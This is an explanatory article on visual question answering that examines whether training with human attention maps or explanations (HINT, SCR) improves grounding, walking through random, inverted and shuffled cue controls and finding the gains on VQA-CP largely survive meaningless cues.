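# Do grounding gains survive random and irrelevant cue controls?

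## How are models trained with cues, and why does a gain need a control?

A neural network that answers questions usually learns from examples that pair an input with the right answer. These examples don't show which part of the input the answer depends on. Some training methods add that information as a cue, an extra label that marks which parts of the input matter for the answer. A cue can be a map of where people looked in a picture, a set of highlighted words in a text, or a written explanation. Cues are meant to improve grounding, which means that the model bases its answer on the relevant parts of the input rather than on some other pattern that happens to accompany the answer in the training data. Researchers who add cues often report higher test scores and credit the content of the cues. However, adding cues also changes several other things about training, so this explanation needs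 to be tested.

*VISFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022) describes how researchers have tried cues in image classification, text classification and visual question answering. The methods are easiest to explain in visual question answering, which is also where serious doubt arose about whether the cues caused the gains.

### Answering questions about pictures

*VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015) proposed the task of answering a free-form question about an image. Its dataset holds about 250,000 images, 760,000 questions and 10 million answers. Most answers are a word or two long, so researchers usually treat the task as a choice from a fixed list. The model scores every answer on the list, and the one with the highest score is its answer. Several people answer each question and they do not always agree, so *VQA* came with a graded scoring rule, which *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual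 Grounding Methods in VQA* (2024) restates. An answer earns full credit if at least three of ten annotators gave it, and a third of the credit for each annotator if fewer did. The accuracies below are percentages under this rule.

Most of the cue studies start from the UpDn ("bottom-up top-down") model, which Anderson, He and colleagues (2017) describe in *Bottom-Up and Top-Down Attention for Image Captioning and Visual Question Answering*. It works in four steps.

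1. An object detector finds regions of the image that seem to contain something, and turns each region $i$ into a vector $v_i$ of 2,048 numbers. An image can yield up to 100 regions, but the top 36 work almost as well, and later studies commonly use 36.
2. A small recurrent network reads the question and turns it into a vector $q$.
3. The model computes a weight for each region from $v_i$ and $q$ together, then takes the weighted average of the region vectors. These weights are the model's attention.
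4. The model multiplies a transformed version of that average by a transformed version of $q$, number by number, and converts the product into a score between 0 and 1 for each of 3,129 candidate answers.

The question enters separately from the image, at the last step, so the model can answer without relying much on the image. It can favor whichever answer usually follows similar wording. In *Making the V in VQA Matter*, Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) measured how well this works in the original dataset. "Tennis" is the right answer to 41% of the questions that begin "What sport is", and "2" to 39% of those that begin "How many". For questions that begin "Do you see a", answering "yes" every time, without using the rest of the question or the picture, scores 87%, because people wrote the questions while looking at the pictures and mostly asked about things that were there. Researchers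 call these regularities language priors. A model that Goyal and colleagues trained on questions alone, without images, scored 48.21, against 60.36 for the best full model they tried.

Newer models can still answer many benchmark questions without the image. In *DatBench*, the DatologyAI Team (2026) tested 27 recent vision-language models on standard benchmarks with the images removed and found that language priors alone were enough to answer over 70% of the questions in VQA v2, a widely used dataset. This figure depends heavily on the questions, though. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026) wrote new questions for 540 images so that the wording would reveal little about the answer, and the scores of six open-weight models fell to between 1% and 9% when the images were removed.

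### Two datasets, two kinds of test

VQA v2 was an attempt to weaken the priors. For each image, question and answer in the original data, Goyal and colleagues showed annotators 24 similar images and asked them to pick one for which the same question made sense but had a different answer. A model that ignores the image gets at least one of the two wrong. The balancing was incomplete. Annotators found no suitable partner image for 22% of the questions, and a model without images, retrained on the balanced data, still scored 43.01.

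The training and test questions of VQA v2 come from the same distribution, which makes the test in-distribution. If "baseball" is a common answer to "What sport" questions in training, it is also common in the test, so memorising that still helps a model score well.

Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017), in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, broke that link with VQA-CP ("changing priors"). They pooled the training and validation questions of VQA v2 and grouped them by opening words and answer, so that all the "What color is the" questions with the answer "white" formed one group. They put each whole group into either the training set or the test set, so no pairing of question type and answer appears in both. They kept as much vocabulary shared as possible, and about 99% of the content words in the test questions also occur in training. The test set therefore has familiar concepts in unfamiliar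 proportions, which makes it out-of-distribution. Teney and colleagues (2020) point out in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* that these proportions are roughly the opposite of those in training.

The question-only model drops from 43.01 on VQA v2 to 15.95 on VQA-CP v2, which was built from it, and a strong model with full access to the images drops from 59.71 to 36.33. Agrawal and colleagues took this as evidence that models had been relying on priors, and VQA-CP became the usual benchmark for showing that a new method had improved grounding. A grounded model should do well on VQA-CP, but a high score does not prove grounding, because anything that makes a model rely less on the training priors may also raise the score.

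### Where the cues come from

The best-known cues are human attention maps. In *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*, Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016) gave paid annotators a question and a blurred picture, and had them sharpen parts of the picture by rubbing with the mouse. The map records which parts a person sharpened. The researchers tried three versions of the task. Annotators who did not know the answer often stopped too soon. When counting players, for example, they would uncover two and miss the third. The version that worked best showed annotators the answer and asked them to sharpen as little as possible. A second group of people, who saw only the resulting partly sharpened pictures, scored 78.7, close to the 80.0 that people score with the original images.

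The collection, VQA-HAT, covers 58,475 training questions and 1,374 validation questions. Its maps are a noisy measure of relevance. Different people's maps for the same question have a rank correlation of 0.623, where 1 would mean that they order the parts of the picture identically. An artificial map that marks only the centre of the picture has a rank correlation of 0.458 with the human maps, so some of what a human map contains is just a general focus on the centre.

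Written explanations are a second source. Park, Hendricks and colleagues collected them for 32,886 question-answer pairs in the VQA-X dataset (*Multimodal Explanations*, 2018). For example, the explanation for answering "yes" to "Can these people arrest someone?" is that they are Vancouver police. The researchers avoided questions with little to explain, such as the colour of a banana, and favoured those that annotators had rated as needing a person aged nine or older, so VQA-X is not a random sample of the questions in VQA.

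A third source of cues is existing object annotation, meaning labelled boxes or outlines around objects in an image. *Interpretable Visual Question Answering by Visual Grounding from Attention Supervision Mining* (Zhang, Niebles and Soto, 2018) used the boxes in Visual Genome, a large annotated image collection. It kept a box if the object's name matched an informative noun in the question or answer, and combined these boxes with others around larger regions. This gave about 700,000 of a million question-answer pairs a usable cue without new human labelling.

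UpDn works on regions, so each cue has to become one number per region. For an attention map, Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Taking a HINT*, compare the map inside a region's box with the map outside it. Let $E_{in}$ be the average value of the map over the pixels inside the box and $E_{out}$ the average over all the other pixels. The score of region $k$ is

$$s_k = \frac{E_{in}(k)}{E_{in}(k) + E_{out}(k)}$$

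A region with an average of 0.6 inside and 0.2 outside gets 0.75. A region that people sharpened no more than the rest of the picture gets 0.5. For annotated boxes, Ying and colleagues instead score each detected region by its overlap with the nearest relevant box, measured as the area the two share divided by the total area they cover. In *Self-Critical Reasoning for Robust Visual Question Answering*, Wu and Mooney (2019) work from written explanations. They extract the nouns, compare their word vectors with those of the detector's object names, and keep the regions of the six closest objects, without ranking them.

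### Sensitivity, and the two losses

A cue gives the importance that people attach to each region. To train on it, one also needs a number for the importance of that region to the model. The studies use sensitivity, which measures how strongly a small change in one region would change the model's score for an answer. In Wu and Mooney's notation, with $P(a \mid V, q)$ for the score of answer $a$ given all the regions $V$ and the question $q$,

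$$S(a, v_i) = \left(\nabla_{v_i} P(a \mid V, q)\right)^{T} \mathbf{1}$$

The gradient $\nabla_{v_i} P$ is a list of 2,048 slopes, one for each number in the region's vector $v_i$. Multiplying by $\mathbf{1}$, a vector of ones, adds them up. The sum is the rate at which the score rises when every number in $v_i$ increases by the same tiny amount.

Selvaraju and colleagues also tried comparing the cue with the model's existing attention weights, but this did not help on VQA-CP. Attention determines only how much of each region reaches the later layers, and those layers may not use it. They also masked regions one at a time and recorded how much the answer's score changed. The size of that change had a rank correlation of 0.48 with sensitivity and only 0.10 with attention.

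Their method, HINT (Human Importance-aware Network Tuning), starts with an UpDn model that has already been through ordinary training, and then continues training it with an extra term. For each example, it computes the sensitivity $\alpha$ of the correct answer to every region and goes through all pairs of regions. A pair counts as misranked if people placed region $r$ above region $r'$ while the model's sensitivities put $r'$ above $r$. The loss adds up the sizes of these disagreements:

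$$L_{HINT} = \sum_{(r', r)\ \text{misranked}} \left|\alpha^{r'} - \alpha^{r}\right| + \lambda L_{task}$$

Here $L_{task}$ is the ordinary loss for wrong answers, with weight $\lambda = 10$. Suppose people rank a banana above a hand and the hand above a wall, and the model's sensitivities are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.2. The banana falls below the hand by 0.3 and below the wall by 0.1. The hand and the wall are in the right order and add nothing, so the penalty is 0.4. Only the order of the human scores affects the penalty. Because sensitivity is already a gradient, training takes the gradient of a gradient, which changes parameters throughout the network.

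Wu and Mooney noticed a gap in this scheme. A model can be sensitive to the right region and still give the wrong answer, because the wrong answer is sensitive to that region too. Their method, SCR (self-critical reasoning), adds two terms. The first needs only the short list $I$ of probably important objects. For each object on the list, it adds up the amounts by which objects off the list exceed it in sensitivity for the correct answer $a_{gt}$, and it takes the smallest of these totals:

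$$L_{infl} = \min_{v_i \in I} \sum_{v_j \notin I} \max\left(S(a_{gt}, v_j) - S(a_{gt}, v_i),\ 0\right)$$

The penalty vanishes as soon as one listed object matches or beats everything off the list. The object that achieves the minimum, $v^*$, counts as the most influential one. The second term deals with wrong answers. It takes the set $B$ of up to five answers that the model currently scores above the correct one, and penalises their sensitivity to $v^*$:

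$$L_{crit} = \sum_{a \in B} w(a)\left(S(a, v^*) - S(a_{gt}, v^*)\right)$$

The weight $w(a)$ is small for near-synonyms of the correct answer, so the penalty for "cattle" is small when the correct answer is "cow". In Wu and Mooney's example, the model mistakes a bathroom for a bedroom because bedrooms are far more common in training. A person would use the sink to identify the room. The second term lowers the sink's contribution to "bedroom" relative to its contribution to "bathroom".

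Both papers reported large gains on VQA-CP.

| Training | Source of the cue | VQA-CP v2 test | VQA v2 validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn, baseline in the HINT paper | none | 39.49 | 62.85 |
| UpDn with attention alignment | VQA-HAT maps | 39.37 | 63.24 |
| UpDn with HINT | VQA-HAT maps | 46.73 | 63.38 |
| UpDn, baseline in the SCR paper | none | 39.7 | 63.5 |
| UpDn with SCR | nouns in question and answer | 48.47 | 62.3 |
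| UpDn with SCR | VQA-HAT maps | 49.17 | 62.2 |
| UpDn with SCR | VQA-X explanations | 49.45 | 62.2 |

HINT gained about 7 points on VQA-CP and SCR gained almost 10, with cues for only a small share of the data (6% for HINT, by Selvaraju and colleagues' count, and 5% for SCR with VQA-X). The changes on VQA v2 were small, with HINT up half a point and SCR down more than a point. There was also some direct evidence of better grounding, as HINT raised the rank correlation between the model's sensitivities and the human maps from −0.09 to 0.18 (1 is perfect agreement). The model was still far from relying on the regions people rely on.

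In the table, the version of SCR that used nouns from the question and answer needed no human explanations or maps. Its lists contained only 57.1% of the objects in the VQA-X lists and 54.3% of those in the VQA-HAT lists, yet it scored within a point of the versions with human cues. This shows that much of the cues' content could change with little effect on the score. It does not show that content is irrelevant, because nouns from the question are sensible cues.

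### What else changes when a cue is added

The total gain is the score with real cues minus the score of the baseline without them. Both papers attribute most or all of this gain to better grounding. But the model with cues also differs from the baseline in other ways.

The most obvious extra is the penalty itself. With 36 regions there are 630 pairs to rank, and any ranking, even a senseless one, would conflict with the model's sensitivities on some pairs. The penalty would then change the model's parameters in ways that interfere with fitting the training answers. Any change to training that limits how closely a model fits its training data is called regularisation, and it can improve test scores even when the ranking is meaningless. This may happen on VQA-CP, where fitting the training answers closely lowers test scores.

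The cue-trained models also get extra training. HINT is a second stage after ordinary training. SCR adds two stages, each with up to 15 passes over its data and a learning rate a hundred times lower than in the first stage. A baseline that stops after the first stage has therefore had less training as well as a different kind of training.

Only some questions have cues, and the extra stages of SCR run only on those. In VQA-X, these are a small set of questions chosen because they were worth explaining, and their mix of question types and answers may well differ from that of the full training set. Results that appear side by side can also come from different fine-tuning data. *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020) reports that the published HINT score on VQA v2 comes from fine-tuning on the whole training set, while the other published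 scores come from fine-tuning only on the examples with cues.

A cue loss also adds settings to tune, including its weight, the learning rate of each added stage, when to stop training, and the length of the object list. Wu and Mooney compared weights on the VQA-CP test data. Four weights for the first SCR term gave scores from 46.6 to 47.8, and four for the second gave 48.7 to 49.5. Teney and colleagues found that almost every method for VQA-CP used the test data this way, because the dataset has no official validation set, and they call the practice a subtle form of overfitting. Tuning the weights changes the score too little to explain most of a 10-point gain, but it changes the score as much as switching from one kind of cue to another. Shrestha and colleagues later found that SCR worked better in their own runs with learning rates and loss weights other than the published ones.

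One comparison in the HINT paper helps narrow down the cause of the gain. For the attention-alignment row of the table, Selvaraju and colleagues kept the human maps, the ranking loss and the rest of the procedure, but applied the loss to attention weights instead of sensitivities. The score on VQA-CP did not rise. So neither further training on the selected examples nor the presence of human cues is enough to produce the gain, and something about penalising sensitivities is necessary. The comparison does not show whether the human ranking is also necessary, because both versions used it.

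*Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018) lists the failure to identify the sources of empirical gains as one of the field's bad habits, and notes that when a paper proposes many changes together, sometimes just one of them is responsible. The usual remedy is ablation, which means removing one component and checking whether the gain disappears. Removing the cues doesn't isolate their effect, because it also removes the loss that depends on them, along with the penalty, the extra stages and the selected data. The experiment has to keep all of these and change only the cues' content, by training the same model with the same loss on the same examples, but with cues that point to the wrong regions or to none in particular. When Shrestha and colleagues did this with HINT and SCR, the gains on VQA-CP hardly changed.

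## What does each control condition keep, and what does it remove?

A control condition repeats the training but replaces the real cues with something else. In the experiment by Shrestha and colleagues, every version of HINT started from an UpDn model that had already completed 40 passes of ordinary training, then trained on the same questions (the ones with human attention maps) with the same learning rate and the same weight on the ranking loss. The versions of SCR also shared their questions, their two extra stages and their settings. Only the importance scores of the image regions differed, so any difference in test scores between two versions of the same method comes from either the importance scores or chance variation between training runs.

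The irrelevant, random and shuffled cue controls keep the loss but change the content that goes into it. A cue-free regulariser removes both the cues and the loss that depends on them.

| Condition | Still matched to the real cue | Removed | Rival explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant cue (one minus the human score) | loss, data, number of updates, information in the map | the right direction | marking regions helps even if the marks are backwards |
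| Fixed random cue (drawn once per example) | loss, data, number of updates, a constant target for each example | any link to the image or question, the spread of human scores | any constant target helps |
| Variable random cue (redrawn in every pass) | loss, data, number of updates | any link to the image or question, the spread of human scores, any constant target | the penalty helps by itself |
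| Shuffled cue (a real cue from another example) | loss, data, number of updates, spread of scores, typical locations | the match between cue and example | general features of human maps help, such as a focus on the centre |
| Cue-free regulariser | at most the data and the number of updates | the cues and their loss | anything that hinders fitting the training answers helps |

### Irrelevant cues

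Shrestha and colleagues made their irrelevant cues by subtracting each human score from one, so the regions people cared about least get the highest scores. This removes no information, because subtracting from one again restores the original map.

A small example shows how inversion changes the penalty. It uses four regions instead of HINT's 36 and leaves out the ordinary loss for wrong answers. People give regions A, B, C and D the scores 0.9, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. The model's sensitivities to them are 0.1, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. As in HINT, the penalty for a misranked pair is the difference between its two sensitivities.

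| Pair | Difference in sensitivity | Cost with human cue | Cost with inverted cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| A, C | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| A, D | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| B, C | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| B, D | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| C, D | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Sum | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The model ranks region A too low, though people put it first, and has the other three regions in the human order. The penalty is therefore 0.6 with the human cue and 0.4 with the inverted one. The two add up to 1.0, the sum of all the differences, because every pair is in the wrong order under exactly one of the two cues, unless two regions tie.

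A little algebra takes this further. For a pair in which people put region $r$ above region $r'$, the cost is

$$\max\left(\alpha^{r'} - \alpha^{r},\ 0\right) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left|\alpha^{r'} - \alpha^{r}\right| + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\alpha^{r'} - \alpha^{r}\right)$$

Flipping people's preference between two regions changes the sign of the second term on the right but leaves the first term unchanged. Summed over all pairs in the example, the first term is 0.5, and the second is 0.1 for the human cue and −0.1 for the inverted one. So both versions of HINT contain the same penalty, 0.5 in this example, which does not depend on what people marked and disappears only when the model is equally sensitive to every region.

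The cues still push the model in different directions. In the example, a small training step with the human cue raises the sensitivity to A and lowers the other three. A step with the inverted cue lowers the sensitivity to B and raises the sensitivity to D.

A model can satisfy an inverted cue, however, while the relevant regions still strongly influence its answers. Sensitivity is negative when a small increase in a region's numbers lowers the answer's score, and Wu and Mooney kept negative values because they are evidence against an answer. The inverted ranking puts the relevant regions at the bottom of the scale, which is a large negative number rather than zero.

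If real and inverted cues lead to the same test score, the direction of the cue didn't matter for that score. The model may still have gained something from the consistent separation of foreground and background, which both cues supply. Random cues remove both the direction and this consistent separation.

### Random cues, fixed and redrawn

For their random cues, Shrestha and colleagues gave each region a score drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. In one version they drew each example's scores once and kept them throughout training, and in another they drew new scores in every pass over the data.

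If the order is random, each pair has a one-in-two chance of being the wrong way round, so its expected penalty is half the difference in sensitivity. In the example, these penalties add up to 0.15 + 0.1 + 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.5, which is exactly the part of the penalty that the human and inverted cues share. On average, this pulls the sensitivities together, lowering those to B and C and raising those to D and A. Variable random cues therefore penalise unequal sensitivities regardless of what is in the image.

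This calculation gives an average, but individual draws vary a lot. An order that agrees with the model adds no penalty, while the reverse order adds a penalty of 1.0. This noise can have its own effects. In *DisturbLabel*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2016) tested something similar to the variable random cue. They trained image classifiers while replacing a small share of the correct labels with random ones, redrawn at every step. With ten classes and a noise rate of 10%, the average label for an image is 0.91 for the correct class and 0.01 for each of the others. Training directly on these averages gave nearly the same accuracy as ordinary training, and the redrawn noise did better than both. With only 600 handwritten digits to train on, it cut the test error from 10.92% to 6.38%. Variable random cues may therefore regularise a model both through their average pull towards equal sensitivities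 and through the noise around that average. The comparison is imperfect because most labels in *DisturbLabel* stay correct, whereas a random cue has no correct part.

Fixed and variable scores can train a model in different ways. With a fixed cue, each image-question pair has the same arbitrary order in every pass, so a large enough network can lower the penalty by memorising these orders one example at a time. With a variable cue, the order in one pass doesn't predict the order in the next, so the only reliable way to lower the penalty is to even out the sensitivities. How much a network memorises in practice depends on how long it trains, and the first added stage of SCR in the experiment by Shrestha and colleagues lasted at most 12 passes. Ying and colleagues treat fixed and changing random masks as separate conditions, and for one of their training objectives the two moved accuracy in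 opposite directions.

Random cues can also be right by chance. Wu and Mooney limited SCR's list of important objects to six. Six regions picked at random from 36 share one region on average with the real list, and about 70% of such random lists share at least one. Detected regions often overlap too, so a region that isn't on the real list may still cover part of the relevant object. One well-placed object is enough for the first term of SCR's loss, so a random list can sometimes act as a correct cue. Across the whole training set, random cues carry no information about relevance, but they aren't systematically wrong, as inverted cues are.

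The same loss can produce penalties of different sizes under different cues. Suppose SCR's list has two places in the four-region example. The human cue lists A and B, and since the model is already most sensitive to B, the first term of the loss is zero. The inverted cue lists C and D, and the penalty is 0.1. The average penalty over all six possible lists is 0.08. In this example, only the control cues would change the model.

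With HINT, the penalties probably start out closer. Selvaraju and colleagues found that an untuned model's sensitivities were almost unrelated to the human maps, so roughly half the pairs will be in the wrong order whichever cue is used. The penalties can diverge later, because a model can learn to satisfy a real cue but not one that keeps changing.

### Shuffled cues and the spread of scores

Uniform random scores differ from human ones in their distribution as well as in which regions score high. They spread evenly between 0 and 1, so about a tenth of the regions score above 0.9 and another tenth below 0.1. A human map usually has a few high scores and many low ones.

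Whether the spread of the scores matters depends on the loss. HINT uses only the order of the scores, so the spread matters only through ties. Regions that nobody sharpened all score zero, so the human scores don't rank them against each other. If 20 of the 36 regions tie in this way, 190 of the 630 pairs can't be misranked. Uniform random scores almost never tie, so all 630 pairs can be misranked. The spread doesn't affect SCR as long as the list has the same length.

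Other losses use the size of the scores directly. For most of their objectives, Ying and colleagues label a region important if its score is above a threshold, which they set separately for each dataset. For GQA, a dataset of questions about photographs, the threshold is 0.3, so uniform random scores would mark 70% of regions as important. A human score in GQA is the region's overlap with a relevant object, and when there is only one such object, most regions overlap it little or not at all. For CLEVR-XAI, which uses computer-generated scenes, the threshold is 0.85, so uniform random scores would mark only 15%. A control with uniform random scores would therefore change how much of the picture counts as important as well as which parts do, and either change could cause a difference in test scores.

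An experiment with brain recordings shows how far such a mismatch can distort a control. In *Improved object recognition using neural networks*, Federer, Zylberberg and colleagues (2019) trained networks to classify small pictures while also imitating activity from the visual cortex of monkeys. The same question about content applies to these recordings, although they are not cues in the sense of marked regions. The researchers measured how similar the monkeys' neural responses were to each pair of 270 photographs, using the cosine of the angle between the two lists of firing rates. An added loss penalised the network if its own responses to a pair were more or less similar than the monkeys' responses.

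As controls, Federer and colleagues replaced the recordings with random numbers. One set had the same mean (0.495) and standard deviation (0.582) as the real data, and the other had the same standard deviation but a mean of 5. Both sets are meaningless, but they train the network towards very different targets. The expected similarity of two long random lists is close to $\mu^2 / (\mu^2 + \sigma^2)$, where $\mu$ is the mean and $\sigma$ the standard deviation. This is about 0.42 for the matched numbers and 0.99 for the mismatched ones. With the mismatched set, the loss therefore pushes the network to respond to all the photographs in almost the same way, even though its task is to tell them apart. A control like this can do badly because it harms the network, which makes the real data look good by comparison.

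Shuffling avoids the problem because it uses real cues. Knights (2026), in *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost*, applied it to an image classifier that was learning to match maps of where people look in an image. The control used the same procedure but paired each image with a different image's map. This keeps the number of maps and their overall statistics but removes the link between each map and its image. Knights shuffled the maps once, before training, so each image kept the same wrong map throughout. A network could memorise these maps, as it could a fixed random cue. Giving each image a new mismatched map on every training pass would prevent that.

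A shuffled map also keeps whatever human maps have in common, especially the focus on the centre seen in the VQA-HAT maps. If real cues helped a model only by directing it towards the centre, shuffled cues would help about as much. Random cues don't favour the centre, so when real cues are compared with them, a benefit from centring would look like a benefit from human judgement about the particular picture.

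How much of this survives depends on the details of the shuffle. Federer and colleagues also shuffled their recordings, but separately for each neuron. This keeps every neuron's range of activity but breaks up the combinations in which neurons fire together, so it removes more than swapping whole recordings would. In visual question answering, every image has its own set of regions, which complicates the swap. Laying another image's attention map over the picture and computing new region scores keeps the typical locations but changes the spread somewhat. Reusing the other image's 36 scores unchanged keeps the spread exactly but scrambles the locations.

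### Regularisers without cues

A cue-free regulariser tests a broader explanation, that anything which stops the model from fitting the training answers closely would raise the test score as much. Shrestha and colleagues built a very simple one. They kept the ordinary loss and added a second loss that treats every possible answer as wrong:

$$L = BCE(P, A_{gt}) + \lambda\, BCE(P, \mathbf{0})$$

$P$ is the list of scores that the model gives to the candidate answers, $A_{gt}$ is the list of correct target scores, and $\mathbf{0}$ is a list of zeros. $BCE$ is binary cross-entropy, the usual loss for scores between 0 and 1, and $\lambda$ is 1. The added term penalizes the model for any confidence, even in the right answer.

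Written out, the two terms combine into something familiar:

$$BCE(P, A_{gt}) + \lambda\, BCE(P, \mathbf{0}) = (1 + \lambda)\, BCE\!\left(P, \frac{A_{gt}}{1 + \lambda}\right)$$

With $\lambda = 1$, this is ordinary training with every target halved, so an answer that should score 1 has a target of 0.5. The right answer still has the highest target, but the model can no longer keep lowering its loss by becoming more confident in it. The formula doesn't include image regions or sensitivities.

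This control shares much less with HINT and SCR than the altered cues do. Shrestha and colleagues applied it to 1% of the training data (either the same 1% throughout or a new 1% for each pass) or to all of it, and neither is the set of questions with cues. The learning rate also differs; for the 1% versions it was $2 \times 10^{-4}$, ten times the rate they used for HINT. If the regulariser scores as well as a method with cues, cues aren't necessary for reaching that score, but the comparison can't show whether the two methods reach it in the same way.

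Ying and colleagues use a cue-free control that stays closer to the method it tests. One of their objectives hides the regions that people marked as unimportant, by overwriting their values with −1, and trains the model to answer correctly from what is left. The control hides a random set of regions instead, chosen anew each time, and keeps the rest of the objective. It could equally be classed as a variable random cue, because marks that are random and constantly changing perturb the training without using any annotation.

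### Dividing the gain

Each control divides the total gain in two. With $s$ for the test score,

$$\underbrace{s_{real} - s_{baseline}}_{\text{total gain}} = \underbrace{s_{control} - s_{baseline}}_{\text{generic effect}} + \underbrace{s_{real} - s_{control}}_{\text{content effect}}$$

The generic effect is what the method achieves with the control cues, including the effects of the penalty, the extra training and the selection of examples. The content effect is what the real cues add. The two sum to the total gain by arithmetic for any control, even an unsuitable one, so their sizes depend on which control is used.

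Boyd, Tinsley and colleagues (2024), in *Training Better Deep Learning Models Using Human Saliency*, trained networks to detect computer-generated faces, penalising any difference between the network's own importance map and a map of the regions people had relied on. As controls, they replaced the human maps with uniform noise, inverted maps, or a blob in the centre of the picture. The score is the probability that the network ranks a random fake face as more suspicious than a random real one, so guessing scores 0.5. Averaged over ten training runs, one of their networks, DenseNet, scored 0.528 without maps and 0.714 with human maps, a total gain of 0.186.

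| Control | Score | Generic effect | Content effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 0.559 | 0.031 | 0.155 |
| Inverted human map | 0.460 | −0.068 | 0.254 |
| Blob in the centre | 0.754 | 0.226 | −0.040 |

With noise as the control, most of the gain comes from the content of the human maps. With inverted maps, the content effect is 0.254, which is larger than the total gain because the network does worse with inverted maps than with none. Part of that 0.254 is harm from the misleading maps, so it overstates the benefit of good ones. With the blob, the content effect is negative, because the network scores higher with the blob than with the human maps. Boyd and colleagues attribute this to having cropped and aligned the faces, so that the centre always held the inner features people tend to judge by. The blob controls for location, and on these pictures location was enough. On pictures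 of irises, where the useful spots are harder to predict, the same network scored 0.848 with the blob, 0.881 without maps and 0.929 with human maps.

The share of the gain that comes from noise can also change with the network. Another network, Inception, scored 0.555 on the faces without maps, 0.675 with noise and 0.704 with human maps. Noise alone accounts for 80% of its total gain, compared with 17% for DenseNet. Boyd and colleagues' statement that noise comes nowhere near the performance of human maps is fair for DenseNet but hardly for Inception.

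Several controls together are more informative than any one alone. Federer and colleagues measured how often a network's mistakes were at least near misses, such as taking a hamster for a mouse. The share was 22.8% without brain data and 23.9% with it, a gain of 1.1 points. The mismatched random numbers gave 22.6%, the matched ones 23.7%, and the shuffled recordings 23.9%. The last two controls show that nearly all of the gain came from the mean of the numbers, and that the match between a recording and its photograph contributed nothing to this measure. With the mismatched numbers as the only control, the content of the recordings would have seemed to explain more than the whole gain. Accuracy followed a similar pattern, except that the real recordings kept a very small lead over the shuffled ones.

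The best control depends on what the researchers want to claim. If the claim is that human judgement about each picture helps, the shuffled cue is the closest match, since it differs from the real cue in little besides that judgement. Variable random cues suit the more basic question of whether the penalty would have helped even if the cues carried no information.

Even with a well-matched control, the content effect is a difference between two training runs and may mix several influences. As the four-region example showed, real cues can produce a larger or smaller penalty than control cues, and the penalty itself changes the score. If real cues improve grounding but the model satisfies them so well that the penalty fades, the weaker regularisation may cancel the gain from grounding. The content effect would then be near zero.

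The result also depends on what one measures. *Improving the Accuracy and Robustness of CNNs* (2022) compared networks trained with real and with shuffled brain recordings. After 100 passes their accuracies were within 0.4%, but the network trained with real recordings was more robust to adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image designed to cause a mistake. In the experiment by Knights, the classifier's attention became more concentrated, as human attention is. Its entropy, which measures how widely attention spreads, fell by 0.043 bits with the real maps and by 0.012 bits with the shuffled ones. More than a quarter of the drop therefore did not require the real maps, and a change in attention need not change accuracy.

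## What happened when two grounding methods were given irrelevant and random cues?

Shrestha and colleagues trained HINT and SCR with human, irrelevant, fixed random and variable random cues, and ran each combination five times. By their count, the questions with cues made up about 9% of VQA-CP v2 for HINT and about 5% for SCR. The scores below are averages over the five runs.

### Overall accuracy on VQA-CP v2

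| Cues | HINT, test score | Generic effect | Content effect | SCR, test score | Generic effect | Content effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (UpDn baseline) | 40.1 | | | 40.1 | | |
| Human | 48.2 | | | 49.1 | | |
| Irrelevant | 48.0 | 7.9 | 0.2 | 49.2 | 9.1 | −0.1 |
| Fixed random | 48.1 | 8.0 | 0.1 | 49.1 | 9.0 | 0.0 |
| Variable random | 48.1 | 8.0 | 0.1 | 49.2 | 9.1 | −0.1 |

HINT gains 8.1 points with human cues and 8.0 with random ones, so the content of the human cues accounts for 0.1 points, or about 1% of the gain. SCR gains 9.0 points with human cues, and two of its three controls gain slightly more.

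HINT with human cues scored 1.5 points above the 46.7 that Selvaraju and colleagues had published, and SCR came within half a point of its published 49.5. The small content effect therefore wasn't caused by a failed reproduction, which could have produced one because a method that barely works leaves little for good cues to add.

The gains with variable random cues are perhaps the most surprising, because these cues have no lasting pattern to learn. HINT still gained 8.0 points and SCR gained 9.1.

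### How small a difference could the tests detect?

Shrestha and colleagues drew 5,000 random, non-overlapping subsets of test questions and, for each subset, averaged each version's accuracy over its five runs. They then compared the resulting 5,000 values per version, two versions at a time, using Welch's t-test, which tests for a difference between two averages without assuming equal spread in the two groups.

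Each comparison gives a p-value, the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if the two versions were equally accurate. A difference is usually called significant if its p-value is below 0.05. Every comparison with the baseline gave a p-value that rounds to 0.0. When the four versions of HINT were compared with each other, the lowest p-value was 0.3, for human against irrelevant cues. The lowest among the versions of SCR was 0.4.

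A high p-value does not prove that two versions are equal. A test on ten questions would find no significant difference between most models, because ten questions are too few to detect one. Shrestha and colleagues did not run an equivalence test, which tests whether a difference is too small to matter, but we can use the size of the test set to estimate what differences their test would have missed.

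The VQA-CP v2 test set has about 220,000 questions, according to *MUTANT* (2020), which describes another training method for the same benchmark. If the 5,000 subsets cover all of them, each holds 44 questions. The score on a single question lies between 0 and 1, so its standard deviation is at most 0.5. The smallest difference between two versions that would count as significant is then at most about

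$$1.96 \times \sqrt{2} \times \frac{0.5}{\sqrt{220{,}000}} \approx 0.003$$

or 0.3 percentage points. The published p-values fit this estimate. It implies that a gap of 0.15 points would give a p-value of about 0.3, and HINT's human and irrelevant cues, which have that p-value, differ by 0.2 points after rounding.

So the test could have missed a content effect of a few tenths of a point, but it was very unlikely to miss one of two or three points, let alone eight. Even allowing for rounding, the content of the human maps probably contributed no more than half a point of HINT's 8.1-point gain. The argument about overall accuracy depends on this bound, and the p-values alone would not support it.

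The test accounts for variation between questions but not between training runs, and another five runs might give a somewhat different average on the same questions. Shrestha and colleagues don't report the spread between runs, but their table gives some indirect evidence that the averages are stable. The four averages for HINT lie within 0.2 points of each other and the four for SCR within 0.1, which would be unlikely if averages of five runs often moved by half a point.

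### Did the versions answer the same questions correctly?

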